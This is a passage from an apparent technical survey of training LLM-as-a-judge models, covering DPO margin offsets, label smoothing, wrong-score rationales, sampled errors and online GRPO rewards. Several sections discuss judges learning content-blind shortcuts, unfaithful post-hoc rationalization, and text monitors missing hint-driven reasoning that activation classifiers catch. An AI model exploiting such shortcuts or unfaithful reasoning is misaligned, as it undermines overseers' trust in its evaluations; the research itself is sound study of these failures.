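A second experiment, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), found that the size of the gap had little effect. It used answers rated from 0 to 6 and varied the minimum gap between the two answers in a training pair from 1 to 5. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, and was highest at a minimum gap of 3. Each figure comes from a single run, so the peak may be noise. The number of pairs also fell from 148,764 to 1,815 as the minimum gap rose, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the gap. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise argues that once the two answers are different enough, making the rejected one still worse brings limited benefit.

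These results only partly apply to score perturbation. Two answers with a large gap between them usually differ in many ways that a model can learn from, but a rejected score of 5 contains no more information about the answer than a rejected score of 4. The argument about scoring errors applies better because it depends only on the numbers.

### Requiring a larger margin for a larger error

Plain DPO, as explained earlier, ignores how far off the rejected score is. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Themis*, changed the loss so that the required margin grows with the error:

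L = −log σ(m − κ × |R⁺ − R⁻|)

Here m is the DPO margin, R⁺ and R⁻ are the scores in the chosen and rejected evaluations, and κ is a positive constant. If κ is 0.5, a pair with a one-point gap starts with a loss of 0.97 and a pair with a four-point gap starts with 2.13. The weight on the gradient starts at 0.62 for the first pair and 0.88 for the second, compared with 0.5 for every pair in plain DPO. The second pair also needs a margin 1.5 higher than the first to reach the same loss.

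Themis is an 8B judge for summaries, translations, stories and other generated text. To get its training data, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate each text ten times and took the most frequent rating as the correct one. After supervised training, they used evaluations with that rating as the chosen side of each pair and evaluations with a different rating as the rejected side. Their ablation gives the average rank correlation with human ratings on six tasks:

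| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.508 |
| Followed by plain DPO | 0.528 |
| Followed by DPO with the rating gap | 0.542 |

Including the rating gap in the loss added 0.014, a bit less than plain DPO had added on its own. This is the most direct evidence here that a judge benefits when the loss accounts for the size of the error. But it is one comparison, and the rejected evaluations were GPT-4's own mistakes, where a larger rating error probably comes with a worse analysis. When a rule picks the score instead, the size of the error reflects only the rule.

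*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) proposed the same kind of loss for training models on answers. Its offset is usually the logarithm of the score difference, so a one-point gap gets no offset, a two-point gap gets 0.69 and a four-point gap gets 1.39. This offset grows much more slowly than the linear one in Themis. When a model was trained to write positive film reviews, it reached a reward of about 0.8 with the logarithm while staying closer to its starting point than it did with the unscaled difference.

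The offset helped most when data was scarce. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced the toxicity of a model's text, while DPO with the offset cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. On summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, the offset version won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons with plain DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. These comparisons used only 100 test prompts, so the advantage is modest at best.

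Adding an offset to DPO doesn't stop the margin from growing. Xu and colleagues point out in *Margin Dynamics* that the offset only shifts the loss curve, so the weight on the gradient stays positive. The size of the offset can also be hard to choose. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which uses a different margin-based loss, reports that too strong a margin on data with small reward gaps sharply degraded a model and made it repeat itself.

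For score perturbation, an offset has a further drawback, which is that it strengthens content-blind shortcuts. Under Atla's rule with evenly spread reference scores, a 3 beats a 1 in 60% of the pairs that contain both. Plain DPO then settles at βu = 0.405, where u is the change in the log-odds of the 3. Suppose the loss has an offset of 1, which is what a two-point gap gives if κ is 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives

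0.6 × σ(1 − βu) = 0.4 × σ(1 + βu)

and the solution is about 0.73. With β at 0.1, the odds of the 3 over the 1 now grow by a factor of about 1,500 instead of 58. This again assumes that training converges and that the judge learns nothing from the answers. Still, a developer who adds an offset has more reason to balance the pairs first.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing deals with doubtful labels by treating every label as slightly uncertain. In DPO, the loss for a pair becomes

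L = −(1 − ε) × log σ(m) − ε × log σ(−m)

where ε is a small number such as 0.1. The second term rises as the margin grows, and the total is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε). Unlike an offset, then, smoothing does give training a place to stop. Xu and colleagues added it to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no frozen copy. With ε at 0.05, it had the highest average score of the methods they compared on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, for all three of the models they trained.

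In a pair that differs by a single digit, smoothing's limit may be too high to restrain the scores. If ε and β are both 0.1, the log-odds of the right score over the wrong one can still grow by 22. In the earlier worked example, growth of 10 gave one score a probability above 99%. With β at 1, the limit would be 2.2, which multiplies the odds by nine. A developer who wants smoothing to restrain the scores should therefore raise β too.

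Smoothing is simpler for a judge that learns by imitation. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a model to answer "A" or "B" when shown two answers, with a share ε of the target probability on the wrong letter. They showed that this loss equals

−log σ(z_A − z_B) + ε × (z_A − z_B)

when A is correct and z_A and z_B are the two logits. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss and the second is a penalty on confidence. There is no β here, so with ε at 0.1 the model stops at a probability of 90%.

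The measured benefit is small. Smoothing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.1% to 83.6% in a 3B model that had first learned to write pairs of answers without any labels. In an 8B model without that first stage, it raised accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% but lowered the result on a second benchmark by 0.8 points. Values of ε above 0.1 made the results worse.

The method also works with more than two labels. On a five-point scale with ε at 0.1, the reference score gets a target of 0.9 and each of the other four gets 0.025, so the method treats a neighbouring score as just as wrong as one at the far end. A developer who believed the error rates in the earlier example could use them as the target instead, with 0.6 on the reference score and 0.2 on each neighbour. Every score would then have a target, so the developer wouldn't have to choose a rejected score that might turn out to be right.

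For essays without images, *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a loss that combines ordinary imitation of the correct score with a penalty on the distance between the correct score and the model's probability-weighted average score. The imitation part compares the correct score with all the others, including its neighbours, while the penalty grows with the size of the error. The penalty isn't enough by itself, because a model evenly split between 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and would receive no penalty when the correct score is 3.

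## Writing a rationale for a wrong score

Once a rule has picked the wrong score, the developer has to decide what text should come before it. Answer B about the Moon has the phases in the right order but attributes them to the Earth's shadow, so its reference score is 2. Suppose the rule changes this to a 4. The chosen evaluation points out the mistake and ends in a 2. The developer can build the rejected one in three ways:

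| Construction | Rejected evaluation of answer B | What the pair can teach | Possible giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the correct rationale | "The order is right, but the Earth's shadow doesn't cause the phases. Score: 4" | Agreement between text and score | The numbers |
| Argue for the wrong score | "The answer lists the phases in order and gives a clear physical cause. Score: 4" | Quality of reasoning | The numbers and the wording |
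| Give no rationale | "Score: 4" | The score alone | The numbers |

If both responses in a preference pair contain the correct rationale, the shared text cancels in the loss and the pair trains only the step from rationale to score. The developer still has to delete phrases such as "this earns a 2" from the rationale, or the judge can copy the right score from it.

Bare scores train the judge's reading of the answer, because no text comes between the answer and the number. But the pair shows only that B deserves a 2 and not a 4, so the judge has to work out that the shadow is the reason. Also, if the judge normally writes a rationale before choosing its score, an improvement in bare scores may not fully carry over.

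Only an argued rationale lets the loss act directly on the reasoning before the score. If c⁺ is the rationale that catches the mistake and c⁻ is the one that defends the 4, the margin is

m = β × [change in log π(c⁺|x) − change in log π(c⁻|x)] + β × [change in log π(2|x, c⁺) − change in log π(4|x, c⁻)]

where each change is relative to the frozen copy. The margin grows if the judge becomes less likely to overlook the shadow. It also grows if the judge merely becomes less likely to write in whatever style the defences of wrong scores have in common.

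### Selene Mini's mismatched critiques

Most of the training pairs in *Atla Selene Mini* include a rationale for both the right (chosen) judgment and the wrong (rejected) one. The rationale didn't support the judgment in 23.7% of the rejected evaluations, but only 0.8% of the chosen ones. Atla used a prompted consistency checker to remove the inconsistent chosen evaluations and kept the inconsistent rejected ones. The trained judge was inconsistent in about 0.1% of 3,000 benchmark evaluations.

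The gap probably exists because arguing for a false score is hard. The model may correctly write that the Earth's shadow doesn't cause the phases and then attach the 4 anyway, which produces much the same pair as keeping the correct rationale. The rejected critique of the humourless author's note only partly argues for its false score, since it praises the note but then complains that it lacks anecdotes and sharp remarks.

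Leaving the mismatched evaluations in may have helped. DPO lowers the probability of the wrong score after the rejected critique, and the push on that score's logit is proportional to one minus its current probability. If the wrong score is a 4 and the critique supports it, the judge's probability for the 4 might be 0.99, which makes the factor 0.01. If the critique describes the 4 as a mistake, the probability might be 0.05 and the factor 0.95, so the push is 95 times as strong. The mismatched evaluations therefore have the larger effect, which is to teach the judge not to contradict its own critique. The matched ones have a slight opposite effect, because they make a 4 less probable after a critique that supports it.

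Mismatched pairs can also harm training. When the critique is correct, DPO makes it less probable just because a wrong score follows it. The judge can also get these pairs right by spotting the contradiction between critique and score, without looking at the answer. If the 23.7% applies evenly to the 70% of Atla's pairs that include critiques, about a sixth of all its pairs are mismatched.

The final 0.1% doesn't show which of these effects mattered. Atla didn't report the rate for the untrained model or for a judge trained after filtering both sides. Imitating the consistent chosen evaluations could have produced the same result by itself.

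### GLIDER's bad annotator

*GLIDER* (Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge with 3.8 billion parameters from the company Patronus AI. To make its training data, a script drew a score at random and prompted Llama-3.1-70B to write a criterion, a rubric, a text that deserved the score and the reasons for it. In the same output, the model also had to choose an incorrect score and give incorrect reasoning.

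For the right score, the prompt asked for detailed reasons that were direct, descriptive and useful for analysis. For the wrong score, it asked for reasoning that looked like the work of "a bad annotator" but was still coherent. The model wrote the incorrect reasoning second and was told to make the two contrast. If the model followed these instructions closely, a judge could do well on the pairs by preferring careful reasoning to sloppy reasoning, regardless of the text being scored.

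Llama-3.1-70B then went through the whole dataset again in the role of an experienced data curator, correcting any scores and reasoning it judged wrong. The researchers then scanned the data by hand and removed 18,258 samples, nearly 14.6% of the roughly 125,000 generated. Besides incorrect rubrics, the reasons they list are mostly problems of form, such as duplicates, non-integer scores and stray markdown. None of these filters targeted wrong reasoning that was too easy to recognise.

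Three annotators checked 100 of the remaining samples. They approved of the chosen score in 87% of cases and the chosen reasoning in 91%. They agreed that the rejected score was wrong in 98% of cases and the rejected reasoning in 100%. The deliberately wrong half of the data was therefore more reliable than the right half, which makes sense because there are many ways to be wrong. But obviously bad reasoning could also explain the 100%, and nobody asked the annotators to identify the bad reasoning without seeing the text.

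GLIDER was a good judge for its size. Its average correlation with human scores was 0.534, compared with 0.328 for the model it started from and 0.548 for GPT-4o. But it also learned from eight outside datasets and by imitation, and Deshpande and colleagues didn't train a version without the incorrect reasoning, so it's unknown how much that reasoning contributed.

### Con-J's hinted verdicts

Con-J's training data combines wrong verdicts the model reached in sampling with wrong verdicts it was told to justify. In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the published version of the Con-J work, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce "hint-driven sampling" for cases where all eight sampled evaluations reach the same verdict. They tell the model that one answer is better and ask it to explain why, naming the better answer in one prompt and the worse answer in another. The two prompts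 differ only in the answer numbers. Although those one-sided cases motivated the method, the algorithm adds a hinted pair of rationales for every pair of answers.

These are the accuracies of the variants they tested:

| Version | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| No hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| No likelihood term | 72.2% | 81.3% | 70.3% |
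| No rationales | 72.6% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Full method | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Dropping the hints lowered performance by 11.1 points on creative writing and 7.6 on mathematics, while the drop on code wasn't statistically significant. This is the best evidence here that arguing for a wrong verdict produces useful training data. However, without hints, questions on which all eight samples agreed yielded no training pairs, so that version also trained on fewer questions. The comparison shows that hinted pairs are better than no pairs, but it doesn't establish that they are as good as pairs made from sampled errors.

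The likelihood term had a weight of only one millionth, which seems far too small to account for the 3.7-point gain on mathematics. The difference may partly reflect variation between training runs.

A judge that gave only verdicts in both training and testing did about as well as one that wrote rationales. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers already contained enough reasoning that the judge didn't need to add more. The rationales mattered more when the training data was biased.

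To test this, they took mathematics pairs in which only the preferred answer was correct, and had GPT-4o alter a growing share of them. In one experiment, it rewrote the preferred answer in plainer language and the other in more formal language. In another, it lengthened the preferred answer with a redundant summary. They then tested the judges on pairs with the opposite pattern. The judge with rationales did significantly better than the one without once the altered share passed 20% for style and 33% for length.

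The effect of length is easiest to see on the original, unaltered test pairs, after training on data in which every preferred answer had been lengthened:

| Judge | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Accuracy when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| With rationales | 68.0% | 58.7% |
| Without rationales | 83.0% | 47.1% |

The gap is 9 points with rationales and 36 without. The two judges had similar accuracy averaged over all the test pairs, so that average alone would not show the difference.

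Con-J was also less affected by the bias than a scalar reward model, partly because of the language model's abilities before training. In one of the style tests, the untrained model was right in 85.6% of the cases where Con-J beat the scalar model, but in only 49.8% of the cases where Con-J lost.

All of these shortcuts were in the answers. The hinted rationales may also contain shortcuts, but the experiments weren't designed to find them.

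Training also made the rationales slightly less consistent with their verdicts. Human annotators compared evaluations from the trained and untrained judge on 100 mathematics questions. The rationales' average correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5, but their consistency with the verdict fell from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. GPT-4o's ratings showed the same trend during training. Ye and colleagues suspect that the labels, which cover only the verdict, improve the verdict faster than the reasoning. The slight push against matching scores described above could add to the drop, since a hinted rationale normally supports its verdict. The drop is small, though, and either explanation could be wrong.

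They also ran a pilot on the quality of the chosen rationales. GPT-4o sorted the chosen evaluations by correctness and consistency, and the researchers trained one judge on 3,181 pairs with high-quality rationales and another on 3,181 pairs with worse ones. The first judge reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%. The worse rationales probably came from harder questions, so quality may not explain the whole gap. The pilot also did not settle how good a rejected rationale should be. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains for good reasoning more directly. It derives criteria from human-written critiques and rewards a judge for critiques that meet them, which improved results on seven benchmarks.

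### Learning the style instead of the error

Answer B doesn't explain the phases correctly, so a model that has to defend a 4 for it may overpraise the order of the phases or stay vague about their cause. If the model has to defend a 2 for answer A, it may invent a fault or exaggerate how much it matters that the answer leaves out the length of the cycle. The judge can then learn to avoid strained praise, invented faults and vagueness without learning to check whether an answer gives the right cause.

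That would barely improve its grading. In normal use, nobody gives the judge a wrong score to defend, so it probably seldom writes in this style. When it overlooks the shadow mistake, it will likely write in ordinary, confident prose, which the training pairs never discouraged.

A giveaway in the wording could also lower the judge's loss much more than one in the numbers. If the wording identifies the chosen side in 90% of pairs, a judge that uses only that clue can lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.325. The content-blind shortcut in Atla's score rule only lowers it to about 0.680. The change in wording can be slight because small shifts in each token's probability add up over a long rationale, as they do when the score comes first.

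The giveaway depends on how the scores were changed. Adding points fills the rejected rationales with praise, so the judge can learn to avoid praise, which may also lower its scores. Subtracting points fills them with criticism and could make the judge more lenient. After a swap, a rejected rationale contains both misplaced praise and misplaced criticism, so its overall tone is less of a giveaway, but its arguments may still sound forced.

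No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether a judge learns this style. The closest evidence is in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), in which seven open models either solved mathematics problems or justified a correct answer they had been given. Simple classifiers that used a model's internal activations could distinguish the two kinds of reasoning for all seven models. Classifiers that used only surface features of the text were near chance for five models and reached 0.64 and 0.67 for the other two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

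Those models were defending correct answers, so they didn't need to praise a mistake or invent a fault. Defences of wrong scores should be easier to recognise. More worryingly, the classifiers trained on instructed justifications were no better than chance at finding reasoning that human annotators had labelled unfaithful, meaning it hadn't produced the answer. A judge that learned to avoid instructed defences might likewise be little better at avoiding its own mistakes.

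Angdembay and colleagues got somewhat better results with a subtler method. They took problems a model had got wrong, added a casual remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by the correct option, and kept the cases where the model switched to that option without mentioning the remark. Classifiers trained on this reasoning transferred to the labelled errors of Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 0.616, but not to those of Qwen-2.5-7B. A developer could try the same with a wrong score and keep the evaluations in which the judge adopts it without being told to. Con-J's hints are closer to direct instructions, because the prompt openly states the verdict and asks for a rationale.

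Reasoning written towards a known answer can have a recognisable manner even when the answer is good. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe it as "linear, confident, and non-exploratory". They found that telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words but made the writing depend more on the answer, apparently because the model had to keep track of what it was avoiding. It worked better to have the model first outline abstract steps, such as planning, inference and evaluation, and then fill them in. Models trained on the resulting reasoning scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning written under the instruction to hide the answer. It is still unclear whether an outline would make the defence of a wrong score less recognisable.

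Work on fake reviews suggests that a developer can't reliably find giveaways by reading a few rationales. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people found fake product reviews easier to spot when the rating was higher, but language models did worse when the sentiment was more positive. A judge may therefore miss praise that sounds forced to a developer, and may pick up on something the developer doesn't notice.

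Length also matters. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.4 flagged only 37% of single synthetic sentences as synthetic and wrongly flagged about 15% of real ones. It flagged 97% of whole synthetic reviews, which had a median of 122 words, because the weak signals in each sentence added up. The percentages don't carry over to a judge's training pairs, since both sides usually come from language models, but weak stylistic signals can add up in a long rationale in the same way.

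Real wrong evaluations can be very specific. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that judges who wrongly rejected a correct answer gave specific reasons rather than vague remarks. On abstract puzzles, they typically derived a slightly wrong rule and applied it. Vague defences of wrong scores would be poor training against such mistakes. But real mistakes can also come with vague rationales. When Con-J's rationale didn't clearly support its verdict, often because Con-J didn't specify which answer it was discussing, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall.

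### Checking the rationales

A developer can look for giveaways by training a classifier to label rationales as chosen or rejected. The classifier sees only the rationale, with any mention of the score removed. It is trained on the rationales for some questions and tested on those for other questions. If chosen and rejected rationales are equally common, guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

A higher result isn't necessarily bad. A classifier with some knowledge of astronomy can reject the sentence "the answer correctly explains that the Earth's shadow causes the phases" without seeing answer B, and the judge should learn to reject it too. Tone can also raise the result if most wrong scores are too high. The developer can control for tone by comparing rationales for correct and incorrect 4s. If the classifier still separates them, the developer has to read some of the clearest cases to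 see whether it relied on facts or style.

A classifier that counts words will catch crude giveaways, but the results from Angdembay and colleagues suggest that it could miss signals available to the judge. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) similarly reports that classifiers reading a model's activations detected hint-driven reasoning better than a monitor reading the text, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. It therefore makes sense to build the classifier from the same base model as the judge, and to treat a word counter that finds nothing as weak evidence that the rationales contain no giveaways.

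The developer should also have one model write the rationales for right and wrong scores under the same prompt, changing only the number. Con-J's hints meet this standard, but GLIDER's prompt doesn't. If the chosen rationale comes from ordinary sampling and the rejected one from a hint, the judge may learn to prefer tentative reasoning to confident reasoning.

Even with an identical prompt, the two tasks aren't equally hard. Most models would give answer B a low score anyway, so defending the 2 is easy, while defending the 4 means ignoring the main fault. One of the measures from Peng and colleagues could show how large this difference is. It calculates how much the model's uncertainty about each token of a rationale drops when the answer is visible rather than hidden, then averages those drops. With the given score in place of the answer, a much higher average for the rejected rationales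 would mean that the model had relied more on the score when writing them.

After training, the developer can show the judge an unrelated answer and measure how strongly it still prefers the chosen evaluation to the rejected one. If the preference barely changes, the judge is reacting to the evaluations without comparing them with the answer. Shortening the rationales is an easier first remedy, since it gives a weak stylistic signal less text in which to build up. Dropping every pair that the classifier gets right would be excessive, because it would also remove pairs whose rationale contains a plain factual error.

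## Other sources of wrong evaluations

A developer can also get wrong evaluations without altering any scores. The developer can have a model grade each answer many times and keep the evaluations that miss the reference score, or change the answer so that an honest evaluation of the original no longer fits. Both methods usually take more work than changing a digit. Their value depends on whether they can produce wrong evaluations for the same answers as altered scores do, and whether they leave fewer giveaways for the judge to learn from.

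### Collecting the errors a model makes anyway

SFR-Judge, the family of judges that Wang and colleagues trained in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, relies on sampled errors at a large scale. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 evaluations for each prompt. Evaluations that agreed with the reference became the chosen side of a pair, and those that disagreed became the rejected side. The 680,000 training pairs are of three types:

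| Type of pair | Share | Chosen side | Rejected side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and judgment | 70% | Correct evaluation from the 70B model | Wrong evaluation from the 70B model |
| Judgment only | 15% | The same, without the critique | The same, without the critique |
| Reconstructing an answer from its evaluation | 15% | The original answer | An attempt by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

Wang and colleagues added the judgment-only pairs because just a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict, so the training signal for those tokens may be diluted. To see what each addition contributed, they trained 8B judges without it:

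| Training pairs | Comparing answers (accuracy) | Classifying an answer (accuracy) | Scoring an answer (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |
| No judgment-only pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| No reconstruction pairs | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |

The judgment-only pairs mattered most, and they are closer to score perturbation than they look. When a judge must pick one of two answers and can't declare a tie, only one verdict is wrong, so without a critique, a sampled error is the same text a developer would get by reversing the correct verdict. Sampling only determines which comparisons enter the data. The 4.6-point drop is therefore some evidence that reversed verdicts are useful, even for a judge that writes critiques when tested. The same pairs made no difference to scoring, where sampling also affects which wrong score enters the data.

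The model that makes the errors also matters. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues took all the correct evaluations from the 70B model and compared two sources of wrong ones. With wrong evaluations from the 70B model, an 8B judge reached 78.8% accuracy on comparisons and gave the same verdict in both orders 85.9% of the time. With wrong evaluations from the 8B model, the figures were 77.6% and 80.7%. They attribute the difference to DPO benefiting from pairs that are harder to tell apart. Another possible cause is that the judge can learn to recognise the author when one model writes every chosen evaluation and another writes every rejected one. Wang and colleagues used the 70B model for both sides in the final data.

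Sampling both evaluations in a pair from one model under one prompt removes the most obvious giveaway of argued rationales, because the model is never asked to defend a wrong score. But the scores themselves can still give away which evaluation is wrong. Suppose the sampling model gives a 4 to 30% of the answers that deserve a 3, but a 3 to only 10% of those that deserve a 4. If the two reference scores are equally common and the developer keeps bare scores in those proportions, the formula for content-blind rules gives log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10. That is a stronger push towards low scores than the 0.85 from adding points in 70% of pairs. The push opposes the sampling model's leniency, but the judge in training may not share that leniency. Wang and colleagues filtered their data to balance the labels, and a developer using sampled errors should do the same.

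### Answers that supply no pair

Sampling needs both a right and a wrong evaluation of the same answer. If each evaluation is right with probability p, the chance of getting both among n samples is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one evaluation is right | 6 samples | 8 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 74% | 83% | 99% |
| 95% | 26% | 34% | 64% |
| 99% | 6% | 8% | 18% |

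The table is symmetric, so an answer that the model grades correctly only 1% of the time also yields a pair in 18% of cases with 20 samples. Missing these hard answers is worse than missing the easy ones, because the judge most needs training on hard answers and has little to learn from easy ones. Score perturbation produces pairs for both as long as there is a reference score.

Sampled pairs can also contain lucky guesses. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better still picks the right one half the time. The developer then gets a chosen and a rejected evaluation, but neither identifies what makes one answer better, and DPO reinforces whatever reasoning preceded the right verdict. A blind guess is right less often on a five-point scale, so fewer chosen evaluations are lucky.

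Yu and colleagues concentrated their sampling on the difficult comparisons. They first had GPT-4o judge each pair of answers in both orders. If it was right both times, they added its evaluation to a set of 20,000 examples for imitation. If not, they had the judge trained on those examples write six evaluations of the comparison. Its right and wrong evaluations supplied 20,000 pairs for DPO. They also balanced the imitation data so that the better answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one.

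These are their results on RewardBench with models of 32 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no judge training | 87.0% |
| Base model, imitation only | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, DPO only | 91.8% |
| Base model, imitation then DPO | 92.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came with the sampled errors. The full method used about 40,000 training examples to match the 92.7% score of the 70B version of SFR-Judge, which used 680,000. Doubling the DPO pairs to 40,000 didn't noticeably help. The comparison suggests that a developer doesn't need to sample errors for every item, but it doesn't prove that choosing difficult items is 17 times as efficient, because the two judges started from different models.

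Selecting the comparisons that a strong judge appears to get wrong also picks up some where the reference label is wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and the strong judge recognises the better answer 85% of the time, whatever the label. It then disagrees with 15% of the correct labels and 85% of the wrong ones. Wrong labels make up about 15% of the disagreements, five times their share of the whole dataset. A second human rating would be particularly worthwhile for these disagreements.

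### Filling the gaps with a second model

Con-J's hinted verdicts are one way to fill in missing pairs. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar step in its main offline method, which uses evaluations collected before each round of training. It started with 707 carefully selected comparisons, with explanations written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and used them to train a judge and a critic. The judge receives two answers and writes its reasoning and a verdict. The critic receives the answers and a verdict, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict.

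The judge then evaluates new comparisons. When it is right, the critic writes reasoning for the wrong verdict, which becomes the rejected side. When it is wrong, the critic writes reasoning for the right verdict, which becomes the chosen side. Every labeled comparison therefore yields a pair, including those that the judge always gets right or always gets wrong.

The method may bring back a giveaway, this time in the critic's writing style. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the critic writes the rejected side in 80% of the pairs. A judge that could recognise the critic's style could lower its average DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.500 without reading the answers. The clue would become stronger as the judge improved. Huang and colleagues trained both models on the same explanations, so their styles may be close, but the critic's conclusion is always fixed in advance. They didn't test whether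 a classifier could tell the two models' writing apart.

They also trained judges online with GRPO, mainly rewarding right verdicts. These are the RewardBench results after training on HelpSteer2-Pref, a set of human preferences:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| The 707 explanations only | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Imitation of correct reasoning | 74.8% | 79.8% |
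| Offline, DPO with imitation | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Online, GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

Accuracy improves much more from imitation to DPO than from offline to online training. Repeating the offline procedure didn't close the remaining gap on this dataset. Llama's accuracy was 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2% after one, two and three rounds. Online training wasn't reliably better either. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that needs an additional model to predict rewards, reached only 73.2% and 79.8%. These results suggest that the offline method is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't afford reinforcement learning.

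### Penalising errors as they occur

Online training has an advantage over any fixed set of pairs because its wrong evaluations always come from the current judge. Suppose GRPO samples eight evaluations, six of them right, and gives a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75, so each right evaluation is 0.25 above the average and each wrong one is 0.75 below it. Training therefore pushes against each wrong evaluation three times as hard as it pushes towards each right one. Once the judge stops making a particular mistake, training stops pushing against it.

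If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, none scores above or below the group's average, so the judge learns nothing from them. Sampled pairs have the same limitation. Here, however, the judge changes during training, so a comparison it always gets wrong at the start may later produce a few correct verdicts.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 in this way on 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 to ordinary user requests and 5,000 to mathematics problems. They created the pairs synthetically, so they knew which answer was meant to be better without asking people. The main version of J1 writes its reasoning and names a winner, earning 1 if it picks the better answer and 0 if it doesn't. Another version writes a score for each answer and earns 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. A third writes both scores and a verdict, but only the verdict affects its reward. The single-answer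 version described earlier uses a scale from 0 to 10.

Another experiment added an explicit penalty for wrong verdicts. Accuracy stayed almost the same on the large PPE benchmark, rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval, which has only 205 pairs. Much of this could be noise, because in standard GRPO the penalty should change almost nothing. If a wrong verdict earns −1 instead of 0, every reward's distance from the group average doubles, but standard GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which has also doubled. Wrong verdicts already count against the judge without the penalty because their rewards are below the group average.

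J1, which was trained online, can also be compared fairly directly with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained offline on the same pairs of answers with two rounds of DPO. On PPE, J1's accuracy was 59.8% at 8B and 69.6% at 70B, compared with 54.1% and 67.9% for EvalPlanner. On RewardBench, J1 was 2.7 points ahead at 8B but 0.5 points behind at 70B. Online training thus seems to help smaller judges more, though the two methods also used different prompts and procedures.

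### Rewards that depend on the size of the error

A right-or-wrong reward treats a judge that misses by one point the same as one that misses by three. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DramaChain Bench*, used a reward that falls with distance. They built a benchmark for AI-generated short dramas, had three professional annotators score each item from 1 to 5 on many criteria, and trained judges on the average human scores. For one criterion, the score part of the reward is

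r = max(0, 1 − |ŝ − s*| / 4)

where s* is the average human score and ŝ is the judge's score. They calculate ŝ as an average of the five possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, so it needn't be a whole number. The largest possible error on this scale is four points, which earns 0. A one-point error earns 0.75 and a three-point error earns 0.25.

To see what this changes, take answer B about the Moon, with its reference score of 2, and suppose a judge writes four evaluations with the whole-number scores 2, 3, 3 and 5. The push in the table is each reward minus the group's average:

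| Judge's score | Right-or-wrong reward | Push | Distance reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.44 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages the 3s and the 5 equally. The distance reward strongly discourages the 5 but slightly favours the 3s, because they are better than this judge's average.

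The distance reward also partly solves the problem of answers that the judge always scores wrongly. If the correct score is 2 and the judge's four scores are 3, 3, 4 and 5, every right-or-wrong reward is 0 and the judge learns nothing. The distance rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the judge still learns to favour 3 and may later reach 2.

A drawback of the distance reward is that it can favour a middle score when the judge is unsure. For example, a judge might believe that the reference score is 1 with probability 40%, 3 with probability 20% and 5 with probability 40%. Under a right-or-wrong reward, it does best by giving a 1 or a 5, which each earn 0.4 on average. Under the distance reward, a 3 earns 0.6 on average and a 1 or a 5 only 0.5. In general, the expected distance reward is highest at the median of the scores that the judge considers possible, so a judge that often can't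 tell good answers from bad ones will crowd its scores towards the middle.

Shi and colleagues gave smaller weights to two other rewards, 0.2 for the correct output format and 0.3 for naming and locating the same defects as the annotators. The reward for defects guards against right scores given for wrong reasons, the problem that led Shao and colleagues to add their meta-verifier. It also needs expensive data, because annotators had to record defects and other attributions, 255,925 in all, along with their scores.

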